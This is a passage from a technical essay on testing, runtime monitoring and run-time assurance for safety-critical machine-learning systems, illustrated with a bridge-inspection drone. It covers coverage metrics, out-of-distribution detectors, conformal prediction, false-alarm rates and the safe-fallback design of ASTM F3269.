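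It seems obvious that chosen scenarios would find more faults than ordinary operation. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, show that this depends on where the fault lies. Suppose the drone has one fault, which affects one of 50 scenarios, and the team can afford 1,000 flights:

| | Fault in a rare scenario | Fault in a common scenario |
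|---|---|---|
| Share of real flights that meet the scenario | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance of failure on such a flight | 1 in 10 | 1 in 500 |
| Overall failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that 1,000 ordinary flights reveal the fault | 9.5% | 63% |
| Chance that 20 flights in each scenario reveal it | 88% | 4% |

Scenario testing easily finds a fault that rarely causes failures and usually misses one that causes ten times as many. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix many such faults and barely improve safety.

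Coverage alone doesn't give a failure rate, so to get one from scenario tests, the team must multiply each scenario's failure rate by its share of real operation and add the results.

### Reducing the number of cells

EASA expects developers to show that their test data covers the whole operational design domain (ODD), but here too it prescribes no method. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. Developers merge related parameters where they can and work out which ones depend on each other. They remove combinations that are physically impossible or pose no danger, and divide the rest into cells. Then they list the cells that no test has covered and add a test for each.

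The researchers tried this on the climbing network from the experimental collision-avoidance system, whose inputs had 55,296,000 possible combinations. They cut this to 192,000 by ignoring the network's previous advice and assuming that the other aircraft flies level. They then removed encounters in which the aircraft were already separating or were too far apart vertically to come within 100 feet of each other's altitude in time, and 76,416 combinations remained. For example, an aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute covers at most about 53 feet per second, so with ten seconds left it can't come that close if the vertical gap is more than about 633 feet.

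The 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations covered only 2,001 of those combinations, or 2.62%. Researchers had run the simulations for another purpose, so the low figure is not a criticism of them, but it does show that the size of a data set is a poor measure of its coverage.

Stefani and colleagues maintain that their reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination. This is convincing for the altitude limit, but less so for the other cuts. Another aircraft can be dangerous while it is climbing. Testers probably should not exclude encounters in which the aircraft are separating either, because the network could wrongly advise a pilot to reverse direction and make them converge. The researchers stress that covering a cell is a weak result, since one data point is enough to count it as covered, whether or not the network gave good advice there.

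### Matching the tests to real use

Test data can cover the envelope well and still misrepresent it. EASA wants developers to show pairwise coverage and also to sample data in the proportions that the ODD prescribes. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

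D = Σ P × ln(P / Q)

P is a band's expected share of real operation and Q is its share of the tests. D is zero when the two match in every band. Suppose the drone will do 50% of its flying in bright light, 30% in dull light and 20% under bridge decks, but the tests are split 80%, 15% and 5%. D is then 0.25, even though the tests include all three kinds of light. The researchers' scale classes this as "moderate", and they would recommend collecting more data in the bands that have too little.

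They applied the measure to the collision-avoidance data. The relative altitudes filled 89.65% of the bins, but D was 1.04, well above their failure threshold of 0.5. In most encounters the aircraft were within 500 feet of each other in altitude, while the target distribution extended to 2,800 feet. A chi-squared test, one of the methods EASA suggests, was not useful because with so much data it found even trivial differences significant.

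The target distributions behind these verdicts came from expert assumptions, so a failure may mean that the target was wrong. The same altitudes were "good" by a second measure, Cramér's V. EASA sets no threshold for either measure, and the researchers would require a pass on both.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, would include the expected frequencies of operating conditions in the ODD itself. These frequencies affect measured accuracy. Suppose an image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. For Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about three to four, the correct figure is 90.7%.

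A complicated ODD has too many cells for experts to assign a probability to each by hand. In Wiesbrock's method, they give the distribution of each condition separately, which for the drone means 30 numbers instead of 15,625. They then add rules for how conditions depend on each other, such as gusts being stronger in winter. An algorithm computes the joint probabilities, and testers draw test cases from the resulting distribution. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic trains, with weather, track, signals and road crossings as the conditions.

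The method also tells testers when they can stop. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure probability and p the one that the designers expect. The required number of test cases is:

n = (z₁ × √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here z₁ and z₂ set the risks of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one, and both equal 1.645 when each risk is 5%. If the image model may misjudge at most 1% of approaches to a cable, and the designers expect 0.5%, they need to test it on about 3,100 approaches. If the limit is 0.1% and they expect 0.05%, they need about 31,500.

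Wiesbrock rejects combinatorial testing as a basis for statistical claims because it ignores how often each combination occurs. Stefani and colleagues want tests in every relevant cell, however unlikely. These positions are mostly compatible, because covering unlikely cells is a good way to look for faults and sampling by frequency is a good way to estimate a failure rate. The drone's designers should do both, using new flights for the estimate after they have fixed the faults.

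### What EASA's research project found

EASA commissioned Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis to find out which existing methods could support such claims. Their two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), used three aviation tasks. The first was to transcribe air traffic controllers' speech, despite noise and accents, with no more than 10% of words wrong. The second was to detect damage on aircraft with 95% accuracy. The third was to reproduce the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

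The project identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. It drew on over 80 references and tested academic methods and commercial tools. No tool could isolate even a subset of those factors, and the experiments on speech data gave no useful results. The project still found several methods worth using together, if experts interpret the results.

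The project's findings on generalisation are more discouraging. A model generalises if it performs about as well on new data as on the data its developers used. A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on the gap between its performance on the two. The project obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. On some measures in the literature, models with better scores even generalise worse. Developers of deep networks therefore still depend largely on testing.

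The project also compared ways of checking robustness, which is whether a model keeps working when its inputs change. Statistical methods run the model on many samples and measure the results. They suit most models, but nobody can sample every possible image. Empirical methods, such as field trials, are practical but give less confidence.

Formal methods can prove that a neural network has a given property. Solvers turn the network's calculations into constraints and search for an input that violates the property. Abstract interpretation passes a whole set of inputs through the network at once, approximating the set with a simpler, slightly larger shape. This is faster, but it sometimes fails to prove a property that is true.

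Most such proofs are local. Engineers might prove that no brightness change of up to 5% will make the model miss the cable in one photograph, but that proof wouldn't cover any other photograph. The project found that global proofs are possible only in special cases where the model has few enough inputs. It recommends combining the three approaches, which seems sensible for the drone. Formal proof could cover small changes to some important images, sampling could cover the rest of the envelope, and flights could check the complete aircraft.

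### Conditions that cause failure without a fault

Road-vehicle engineers use the standard ISO 26262 for hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality". Salako and Muhammad describe the risk here as coming from functional insufficiencies rather than faults. The standard applies to automated functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms, and calls for work during design, testing and operation.

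A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes such an insufficiency. For example, low sun behind a lattice girder might hide a cable in glare even though the drone's camera, software and motors have no faults. With nothing to repair, the designers could add a sensor that doesn't depend on light, improve the model, or remove low sun from the envelope.

ISO 21448 groups scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can test the known hazardous scenarios directly and reduce the risk from each. They can search for unknown ones by studying what could make each sensor and algorithm give wrong results, combining conditions at random in simulation, running the system for long periods in ordinary use, and investigating near misses after release. The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

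The statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often new kinds of conditions will appear, even though nobody can count the unknown ones. The tester divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the length of the test. Suppose the drone's crews fly for 2,000 hours and see six kinds of surprise only once each. New kinds should then appear at a rate of about 6/2,000 per hour, or one every 330 hours. Unless nearly all of the new kinds are harmless, this team can't credibly claim fewer than one collision in 10,000 hours.

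### What simulation adds

Simulation lets testers create gusts beside a pier on demand and crash a drone thousands of times without hurting anyone. If a safety monitor stops a real drone near a cable, the flight log doesn't show whether the drone would have hit the cable. Engineers can rerun the approach in simulation without the intervention, although the answer depends on how good the simulation is.

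Testers can check a simulator by comparing how often it produces failures with how often they occur in reality. In an invented example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has near misses in 17 of 500 real drives (3.4%) and in 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two estimates lie within two percentage points of each other. They calculate only 83%, so the simulator fails. Doubling the number of simulated drives raises the figure to 91%. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 drives (2.9%) and passes.

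The testers next simulate 50,000 drives and estimate a near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%. This narrow range describes only the simulator. The 500 real drives are compatible with a real-world rate from about 1.8% to 5.0%, and simulated drives can't narrow that range unless the testers have other reasons to trust the simulator.

The check is also weak for rare failures. If 500 real flights and 2,000 simulated ones all end without a collision, the rates agree, but they would also agree if collisions were impossible in the simulator. Zhao and colleagues accept this limitation and would add evidence about the simulator's physics and the quality of its development. Two simulators with the same failure rate can also fail in quite different situations.

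Checking the drone's simulator piece by piece would therefore be more useful. Engineers can compare the smear in real and simulated photographs at the same wind speed and exposure time. They can also recreate real flights in the simulator and see whether the image model misses the same cables. The tolerance for omitted dangers should be stricter than for false ones, because a simulator that omits a real danger can get someone killed, while one that adds a few false ones wastes time.

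### Why good test results can mislead

The most common mistake may be testing on data that closely resembles the training data. Suppose the drone's designers have 50,000 photographs from 25 bridges and set aside a random fifth for testing. Photographs taken a fraction of a second apart will end up in both the training and test sets, and the model can score well by memorizing particular bridges. The designers should set aside whole bridges instead, and preferably get the test photographs from a separate team. The National Academies committee recommends that the people who verify a system write their own data requirements and collect their own data. It also suggests altering backgrounds and other irrelevant details to see whether the model has learned a shortcut. For example, a model that finds cables only against the sky would fail if the testers replaced the sky with trees.

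An average can hide a region where the system performs badly. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that detects people on railway tracks and is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one in ten billion light-skinned people and two in 100 million dark-skinned people. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although the system misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Training that minimises average error encourages such gaps because reducing errors in common cases lowers the average most.

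The remedy is to set a limit for each group or region and report each result separately. This requires much more testing. If the drone must meet its limit separately in five bands of light, the designers need about 30,000 failure-free hours in each, or 150,000 in total. They will probably have to reserve separate limits for regions where they have reason to expect trouble or where a failure would be especially harmful or unfair.

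Test conditions may also differ from conditions in use. The National Academies committee describes three causes: training data that covers part of the domain poorly, simulated data that differs from reality, and rare cases that become common after release. Suppose the image model misses 0.1% of cables in bright light and 2% under bridge decks. If 10% of the test approaches were under decks, the overall miss rate would be 0.29%. For a customer that flies half of its approaches under decks, the rate would be 1.05%.

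Designers who have recorded the conditions of each test can correct for this by re-weighting the results to match the customer's mix of conditions. Re-weighting can't show how the system performs in untested conditions, and it gives imprecise estimates for conditions tested only a few times, so some customers will need new tests. Designers can also release the system in stages. They might start with twenty drones on bridges like those in the tests, compare the failures with the forecast, and add more drones or harder bridges only when the results support it.

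## Detecting that the system has left its envelope

Test results apply to the drone only while it stays inside its envelope, so it needs a monitor to check during flight whether it is still there. Designers can measure the envelope's conditions directly, look for inputs unlike the training data, use the model's uncertainty, compare independent channels, or track slow drift in the results. Each method misses some departures and raises some false alarms. An alarm is useful only if the drone can then do something safer, which is a separate design problem.

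### Measuring the conditions directly

ISO 34503 defines the current operational domain as the current conditions around the vehicle. A monitor must determine these conditions and compare them with the operational design domain (ODD). However, the standard's scope excludes requirements for monitoring the ODD's attributes, so a developer could write a compliant ODD that excludes fog and sell a car with no means of detecting fog.

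For the drone, direct measurement means checking a short list of rules, such as wind below 10 m/s and height below 60 m. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers can verify and certify rules like these. The main drawback is the need for sensors, along with some lost flying time because sensors are imprecise. Suppose the drone estimates wind from its tilt, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.8 m/s. An alarm set at 10 m/s will miss half the occasions when the true wind is exactly 10 m/s. To catch 95% of them, the designers must set the alarm at 10 − 1.645 × 0.8, or about 8.7 m/s, and give up some flights in acceptable wind.

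Some conditions, such as roadworks or unusual junctions, have no simple sensor. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) explores using vision-language models, which process images and text together, to describe driving scenes by attributes from ISO 34503. This could cover such conditions, but the monitor is then a learned model too, and fog that impairs the car may also impair the monitor. Direct measurement also misses conditions that nobody listed, such as cold in the drone's case.

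### Inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection needs no list of conditions. The detector scores how unusual each input is compared with the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is a list of the input's features, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

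Suppose the drone's designers use only brightness, b, and contrast, c, each measured in standard deviations from its average. If bright training photographs usually have high contrast too, with a correlation of 0.8, the formula becomes:

D² = (b² − 1.6bc + c²) / 0.36

A photograph two standard deviations above average in both brightness and contrast has a distance of 2.1. A foggy photograph that is just as bright, but two standard deviations below average in contrast, has a distance of 6.3. Each feature is equally far from its average in both photographs, but the foggy one has a larger distance because brightness and contrast usually rise together.

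To set the threshold, the designers calculate the distance for ordinary photographs that they held back from training, and choose the value that 95% of these distances fall below. If the features follow a normal distribution, the threshold is about 2.45, so the detector accepts the first photograph and flags the foggy one. With this threshold, it will also flag 5% of ordinary photographs.

In practice, the features are usually hundreds of numbers from a layer near the network's output, and the score is their distance to the nearest class of training examples. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this approach is basically flawed because a network learns the features that separate its own classes, and nothing in its training requires it to learn others. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested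 the distance score on pairs of pictures, one of a dog and one from the trained classes. The score ranked the dog as more unusual only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the same reason, the drone's model, which learned to tell cables and girders from sky, might treat a kite string as ordinary sky.

A good benchmark result is little reassurance that a detector will work on other data. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors on 17 collections of images, including birds, satellite photographs and line drawings. They set each detector to accept 95% of the images that belonged to a collection, then counted how many foreign images it also accepted. Every detector accepted at least 89% of the foreign images on at least one collection.

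The ranking of two detectors, MCM and MaxLogit, also reversed between image collections. On ImageNet, MCM missed 60% of foreign images and MaxLogit missed 73%, but on the bird photographs MCM missed about 23% and MaxLogit about 2%. MaxLogit measures how strongly an image matches its best label, while MCM measures how far that label stands out from the rest, and which of these is informative varies by collection. A wrapper that rejects an image when either kind of evidence looks abnormal cut MCM's average miss rate on five tasks from 43% to 31%. Even so, nobody should rely on such a monitor alone. De la Jara and colleagues recommend testing detectors again whenever the images or the underlying model change, and a technical standard could reasonably require that.

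In *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) compared four detectors for a neural network that estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages. None caught every kind of disturbance that made the network inaccurate. A simplified distance score did best when the signals were too strong or too weak, the full Mahalanobis distance when they arrived late, and a histogram method when they had a constant offset, but all of these results fell short of the requirements. The two distance scores needed less computing power and memory than the two methods that estimate how common each input is, which matters on a motor-control chip.

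### The model's own uncertainty

Many models attach a probability to each possible answer, so a monitor can raise an alarm whenever the highest probability is low. This takes almost no extra computation, but the probabilities only compare the labels the model was given. A classifier for cats and dogs may therefore assign a very high probability to "dog" when shown an aeroplane. Li and colleagues tested scores of this kind on 14 image models, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. A language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another did worse, accepting over 92% of the examples from two other data sets.

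Designers can also train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Five networks need about five times as much computation as one. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks as the training data grows, even for inputs that remain just as unusual.

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. For a 90% guarantee, the designers hold back n labelled photographs from training. They score each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label, and sort the scores in ascending order. The cut-off, q, is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. For a new photograph, the set includes every label whose score is no higher than q.

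With 99 photographs, q is the 90th score. If q is 0.7, the set includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. A photograph that the model rates as 48% cable, 42% girder and 10% sky therefore produces the set "cable or girder". The guarantee holds because the new photograph's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among the other 99, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th:

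P(correct label is in the set) ≥ 0.9

This works for any model, though a bad one will produce large and unhelpful sets. But it requires exchangeability, meaning the new photograph must come from the same source as the held-back ones, so that shuffling them together would make no difference. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes violations of this assumption as "all too common". A drone outside its envelope has very likely violated it, so the guarantee probably doesn't hold in the conditions where it is most needed.

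The guarantee is also only an average, so sets could contain the right label 90% of the time overall but much less often for photographs of cables. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows both weaknesses. The guarantee held on familiar images but failed on images from a different setting, and it did not hold for individual groups of classes.

### Disagreement between independent channels

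A monitor can also compare two estimates of the same quantity. Suppose the drone measures its distance from a girder with both its camera and a forward-facing laser. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.4 m and 0.3 m, the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of √(0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.5 m. If an alarm sounded whenever the readings differed by more than 1.5 m, about 0.3% of comparisons would produce a false alarm.

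This check requires a second sensor, which adds weight and uses power. When two channels disagree, the comparison can't show which is wrong, so the drone must either carry a third or act on the shorter distance. The comparison also misses any error that both channels share. Thick fog can hide a girder from the camera and scatter the laser, so that both report clear air. Two networks trained on the same photographs probably miss many of the same things. Designers who claim that their channels are independent should have to show what could make both fail at once.

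### Slow drift in results

Some changes are too gradual for any single input to look strange, such as a lens that collects scratches over a year. To find these, designers need to keep checking a sample of results against the truth. Suppose an engineer checks 1,000 cable photographs a week, and the model normally misses about ten. A running total can accumulate small excesses, where m is the number of misses in week t:

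Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + mₜ − 12)

In a normal week the total falls or stays near zero. If misses rise to 16 a week, which would be unremarkable in any single week, the total grows by four each week and passes an alarm level of 15 in the fourth. The method takes an engineer's time every week, and flying continues for four weeks before the alarm.

Conformal prediction helps here because designers who learn the true answers can check whether its prediction sets contain them as often as promised. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case with models that predict chronic kidney disease. Against a target of 90%, the sets contained the right answer for 97% of patients in familiar data but only 22% in a different patient population. Two of the models still gave almost every patient a single, definite answer, so a doctor looking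 only at the outputs would have seen no sign of the problem.

Monitoring only the inputs would take much less work than finding the true answers, but it doesn't show how much harm a change in the inputs does. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of prediction sets containing the right answer fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and 77 in another. Standard tests for changed inputs flagged all eight tasks, but their results had almost no relation to the size of the fall. Heavy reliance on a single input was a better warning sign and could be detected before release. However, it worked poorly for neural networks, and the model whose share fell by only 0.1 points also relied heavily on one input.

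*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten methods for predicting a model's performance on changed data, using 29 data sets and 1,444 trained models. The methods work for some changes, such as artificially corrupted images, but not for all the complicated changes that occur in practice. Designers therefore still need the correct answers for some of the changed data to check how well the model performs.

Medical regulators have begun to ask for this kind of monitoring. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, by Yoo and Bailey, reports that in earlier draft guidance the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expected manufacturers to have a plan for detecting changes in a device's performance and inputs, finding the causes and correcting them. The FDA then asked for public comment by 1 December 2025 on which measures manufacturers use in practice, where their data comes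 from and what should trigger a closer assessment. Such basic questions suggest that the FDA had not yet settled on thresholds it could require.

### False alarms

Departures from the envelope are rare, which makes even a good monitor's alarms hard to trust. Suppose the drone is outside its envelope for 10 of every 10,000 minutes, and its monitor, which checks once a minute, detects 95% of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 5% of the others:

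true alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

Fewer than one alarm in 50 is real. The remote pilot gets three false alarms per hour of flight and a real one about every 18 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

Designers can cut false alarms by requiring several in a row. The table shows the effect when the monitor's errors are independent, and when a false alarm has a 60% chance of repeating in the next minute because the same glare is still there:

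| Alarms required in a row | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, repeating errors | Average minutes to detect a lasting departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 25 | 300 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 180 | 3.3 |

Requiring three alarms removes nearly all the false ones if errors are independent, but fewer than two-thirds if errors repeat. Either way, the response comes over two minutes later, and in that time a drone flying at 8 m/s can travel more than a kilometre. If the ten minutes outside the envelope are ten separate one-minute gusts, the rule will almost never detect them. Checking every second would shorten the delay, but photographs taken a second apart share even more of their errors.

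Voting among three monitors avoids the delay. If each has the same error rates, their errors are independent, and the drone responds when at least two raise an alarm, there would be about 72 false alarms and the monitors would detect 9.9 of the ten minutes. But if low sun sets off all three by mistake in 1% of minutes, that adds about 100 false alarms.

Real monitors can do much worse than these invented ones. Dario and colleagues tested three on a network that finds runways in images from landing aircraft. One checked the aircraft's position and angle against the ODD, another looked for unusual brightness, saturation and similar properties, and the third looked for unusual activity inside the network. The network made errors on 20% of the 2,212 test images. Together the monitors caught 48% of those errors, but they also rejected images the network had read correctly, which made up 31% of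 the test set.

Together the monitors rejected 41% of the images, and discarding 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. This comparison is a little harsh, since a check on the ODD should reject an image from outside it even if the network is right. Among the images that the monitors accepted, the error rate was still nearly 18%. The monitor of internal activity did better alone, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images. In a further test with damaged images, the brightness monitor rejected almost every slightly grainy image, including the 68% that the network still handled correctly, but caught only about 16% of the errors caused by moderate frosted-glass blur. The researchers conclude that such monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

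EASA asks designers to enable the system to check that its inputs stay within the ODD, its outputs within set performance limits, and its confidence at the specified level. Designers should also record the results. The check on inputs covers their distribution as well as their range, so a month of flights entirely under bridge decks could count as a departure even if every photograph was acceptable. These objectives include no figures for missed or false alarms. A technical standard should probably require designers to publish both rates, measured in realistic use, and how many missed and false alarms a customer should expect per 100 hours.

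### People as monitors

Designers often rely on a person to notice what the automatic monitors miss. Research on vigilance gives little support for this when the watch is long and problems are rare. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour.

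Reliable automation can make people worse at noticing its failures. In 1993 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while supervising an automated system that dealt with engine faults. Participants missed more of the system's failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. They did well when supervising it was their only task. A remote pilot with one drone, short shifts and no other duties is therefore a more credible monitor than one who watches four drones and answers the radio.

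EASA adds that as AI systems gain authority, their users become less aware of the logic behind automatic decisions. The remote pilot may see the drone turn towards a pier without knowing whether the image model has missed a cable or the planned route goes that way. Frequent false alarms add to the problem, because a pilot who has dismissed the last 50 will probably dismiss the next.

A professional code could therefore treat a person who watches for rare failures like any other monitor, with a detection rate and a response time that designers have to measure. It should not assume that the person will notice a failure because the manual requires it, or that a warning to "stay alert" reduces the risk by any particular amount. The hospital calculation earlier assumed that a doctor misses one omitted allergy in 20, and that figure needs evidence as much as the model's error rate does. Designers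 can collect it by planting occasional test failures in ordinary work. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans and recording how many the screeners find.

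## Switching to a safe fallback in time

When the drone's monitor raises an alarm, another component has to take control from the image model and bring the drone to a safe state before it hits something. Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. A trusted monitor and a trusted fallback limit what an unverified component can do while the system is running.

### The parts of a run-time assurance system

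The main reference for aircraft is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the American standards body ASTM. The standard offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, the usual practice of checking each component against its specification before release. Design-time assurance rarely works for learned components.

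ASTM calls the unverified component the complex function, though the term covers anything that hasn't been through accepted aviation assurance, even an ordinary part from a car supplier. Trusted components surround it. A safety monitor continuously evaluates the complex function, the behaviour of the whole aircraft, or both. A switch passes on commands from one source at a time, as the monitor directs. A recovery function generates commands meant to keep the aircraft in a safe state. An input manager checks sensor data before the other trusted components rely on it.

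In the bridge-inspection drone, the complex function would be the image model and the route planner that depends on it. To keep the drone away from people, the monitor could compare the drone's satellite position and speed with a map of the cordon. The recovery function could be short, conventional code that makes the drone brake and hover. Neither the monitor nor the recovery function needs information about why the planner produced a bad route.

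Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the trusted parts (the monitor, switch and recovery function) need the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have required. If a failure of the planner could be catastrophic, for example, all three must meet level A. This verification is still demanding, but it applies to components simple enough to specify, trace and test in the usual way.

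As a rough calculation, suppose the planner sends the drone towards a collision once every 100 flight hours, and the designers want fewer than one collision in 10,000 hours. The trusted parts can then fail on at most one dangerous approach in 100. About 300 staged approaches without a failure would support this with 95% confidence, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. The designers needed about 30,000 flight hours when they treated the drone as a single unit.

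The saving depends on the staged approaches resembling real ones and on the rate of one dangerous approach per 100 hours, which the designers have to measure. ASTM says one benefit of run-time assurance is that developers can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. But if a retrained model causes ten times as many dangerous approaches, the drone will have ten times as many collisions, even though the trusted parts haven't changed.

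The idea predates the standard. In 1998 Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and two colleagues described the Simplex architecture, a way to upgrade control software on a running system. A new, high-performance controller ran the system, and a simple, well-verified one was ready to replace it. Sha later called this "using simplicity to control complexity" and gave the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main flight controls used sophisticated software written for it, and a secondary controller used the proven control laws of the older 747. Nagarajan and colleagues trace the term "run-time assurance" for such designs to a 2013 study at the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

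In a Simplex system, the advanced controller may take any action from which the simple controller could still recover. The range of allowed actions therefore depends on how good the simple controller is and how quickly it can take over.

### Working out when to switch

For a drone that recovers by braking, the distance it needs is:

distance = v × t + v² / (2a) + e

Here v is the drone's speed, t is the time taken to detect the problem and switch, a is the braking deceleration and e is the possible error in the drone's position. At 8 m/s, with 0.8 seconds to detect and switch, braking at 4 m/s² and a position error of 2 m, this gives:

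8 × 0.8 + 8² / (2 × 4) + 2 = 6.4 + 8 + 2 = 16.4 m

The drone's operating envelope requires it to stay at least 30 m from people. If the planner fails just as the drone crosses the 30 m limit and steers it straight at them, the drone will stop 13.6 m away from them.

Now suppose the designers fit a monitor that checks once a second and waits for three alarms in a row, because they want fewer false alarms. It needs 3 seconds to detect the problem and 0.3 seconds to switch:

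8 × 3.3 + 8 + 2 = 36.4 m

To stop, the drone would need 6.4 m more than it has, so people get hurt even though its brakes are as good as before and the recovery function works perfectly.

| Speed | Distance needed with a 0.8 s delay | Distance needed with a 3.3 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 7.2 m | 17.2 m |
| 6 m/s | 11.3 m | 26.3 m |
| 8 m/s | 16.4 m | 36.4 m |

The designers could keep the slow monitor if they lowered the speed limit to about 6.7 m/s or moved people back to 37 m, with some margin. But they have to choose the speed limit, the cordon and the monitor together. Whoever tunes the monitor to avoid false alarms needs to know that at full speed each extra second of delay uses up 8 m of the cordon. An envelope should therefore state the longest delay that its limits allow.

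The calculation must also use each term's worst value inside the envelope. In a strong tailwind, the drone may brake at only 2.5 m/s², which raises the total with the fast monitor from 16.4 m to 21.2 m.

ASTM distinguishes two kinds of limit that the drone's table does not separate. The system must never cross its predefined bounds, and any breach counts as a failure of the run-time assurance. The monitor acts at the trigger threshold, which must lie far enough inside the bounds for recovery to finish before the system crosses them. If the designers promise that the drone will never come within 30 m of anyone, 30 m is a bound, and even the fast monitor must act at 46.4 m. Designers should state which kind of limit each figure is, because a customer will probably assume the stricter one.

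The standard's 2017 edition divided the delay further into the time to process sensor data, the time for the monitor to decide, and the time before the recovery function begins to move the aircraft. The manoeuvre itself takes additional time. Designers had to work out these times separately for each recovery function. A drone with two fallbacks may therefore need two thresholds, with the slower fallback triggered earlier.

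Designers also need a rule for switching back. If the drone returns control to the planner as soon as it is 30.1 m from people, the planner may send it straight back across the line. Nagarajan and colleagues warn about this rapid switching, called chattering. A common remedy is a gap between the two thresholds, for example returning control only after the drone has been 40 m away for ten seconds. The 2017 edition also treated repeated recoveries during one mission as a possible sign that the complex function wasn't working properly, so the drone should probably go home after the second or third recovery.

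### Choosing a fallback

Braking and hovering is only one of the drone's options:

| Fallback | Advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Brake and hover | Takes effect quickly | Uses battery power and needs a reliable position |
| Return to the launch point | Gets the drone out of the area | Girders may block the way, and the flight may prolong exposure to bad conditions |
| Continue more slowly and further from the bridge | May finish the inspection | Conditions may keep getting worse |
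| Land immediately | Ends the flight | A road, a river or people may be below |
| Hand over to the remote pilot | Can deal with situations that nobody programmed | The pilot needs time and may not understand the problem |

A handover is usually too slow to be the first response. If the remote pilot needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and take the controls, a drone at full speed travels 40 m before anyone brakes. The drone should brake and hover first, then prompt the pilot for instructions.

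Some fallbacks are deliberately destructive. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center project on cargo drones, in which the trusted parts end the flight if the aircraft crosses a virtual fence, so that it never flies over a populated area. Losing the aircraft and its cargo is acceptable because the land inside the fence is empty.

A road vehicle's fallback aims to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International's J3016 defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. "Minimal" is relative to the options available at that moment. A car stopped on a hard shoulder and one stopped in the fast lane at night may both have reached a minimal risk condition, though the second is at much greater risk of a crash.

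An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so if its learned autopilot fails over the ocean, the fallback has to keep flying to a runway, perhaps for hours and through bad weather. It therefore has to be much more capable than a brake. In one of F3269's examples, a learned autopilot for small aircraft has two layers of protection. A recovery function takes over if the autopilot misbehaves, and the human pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the controls.

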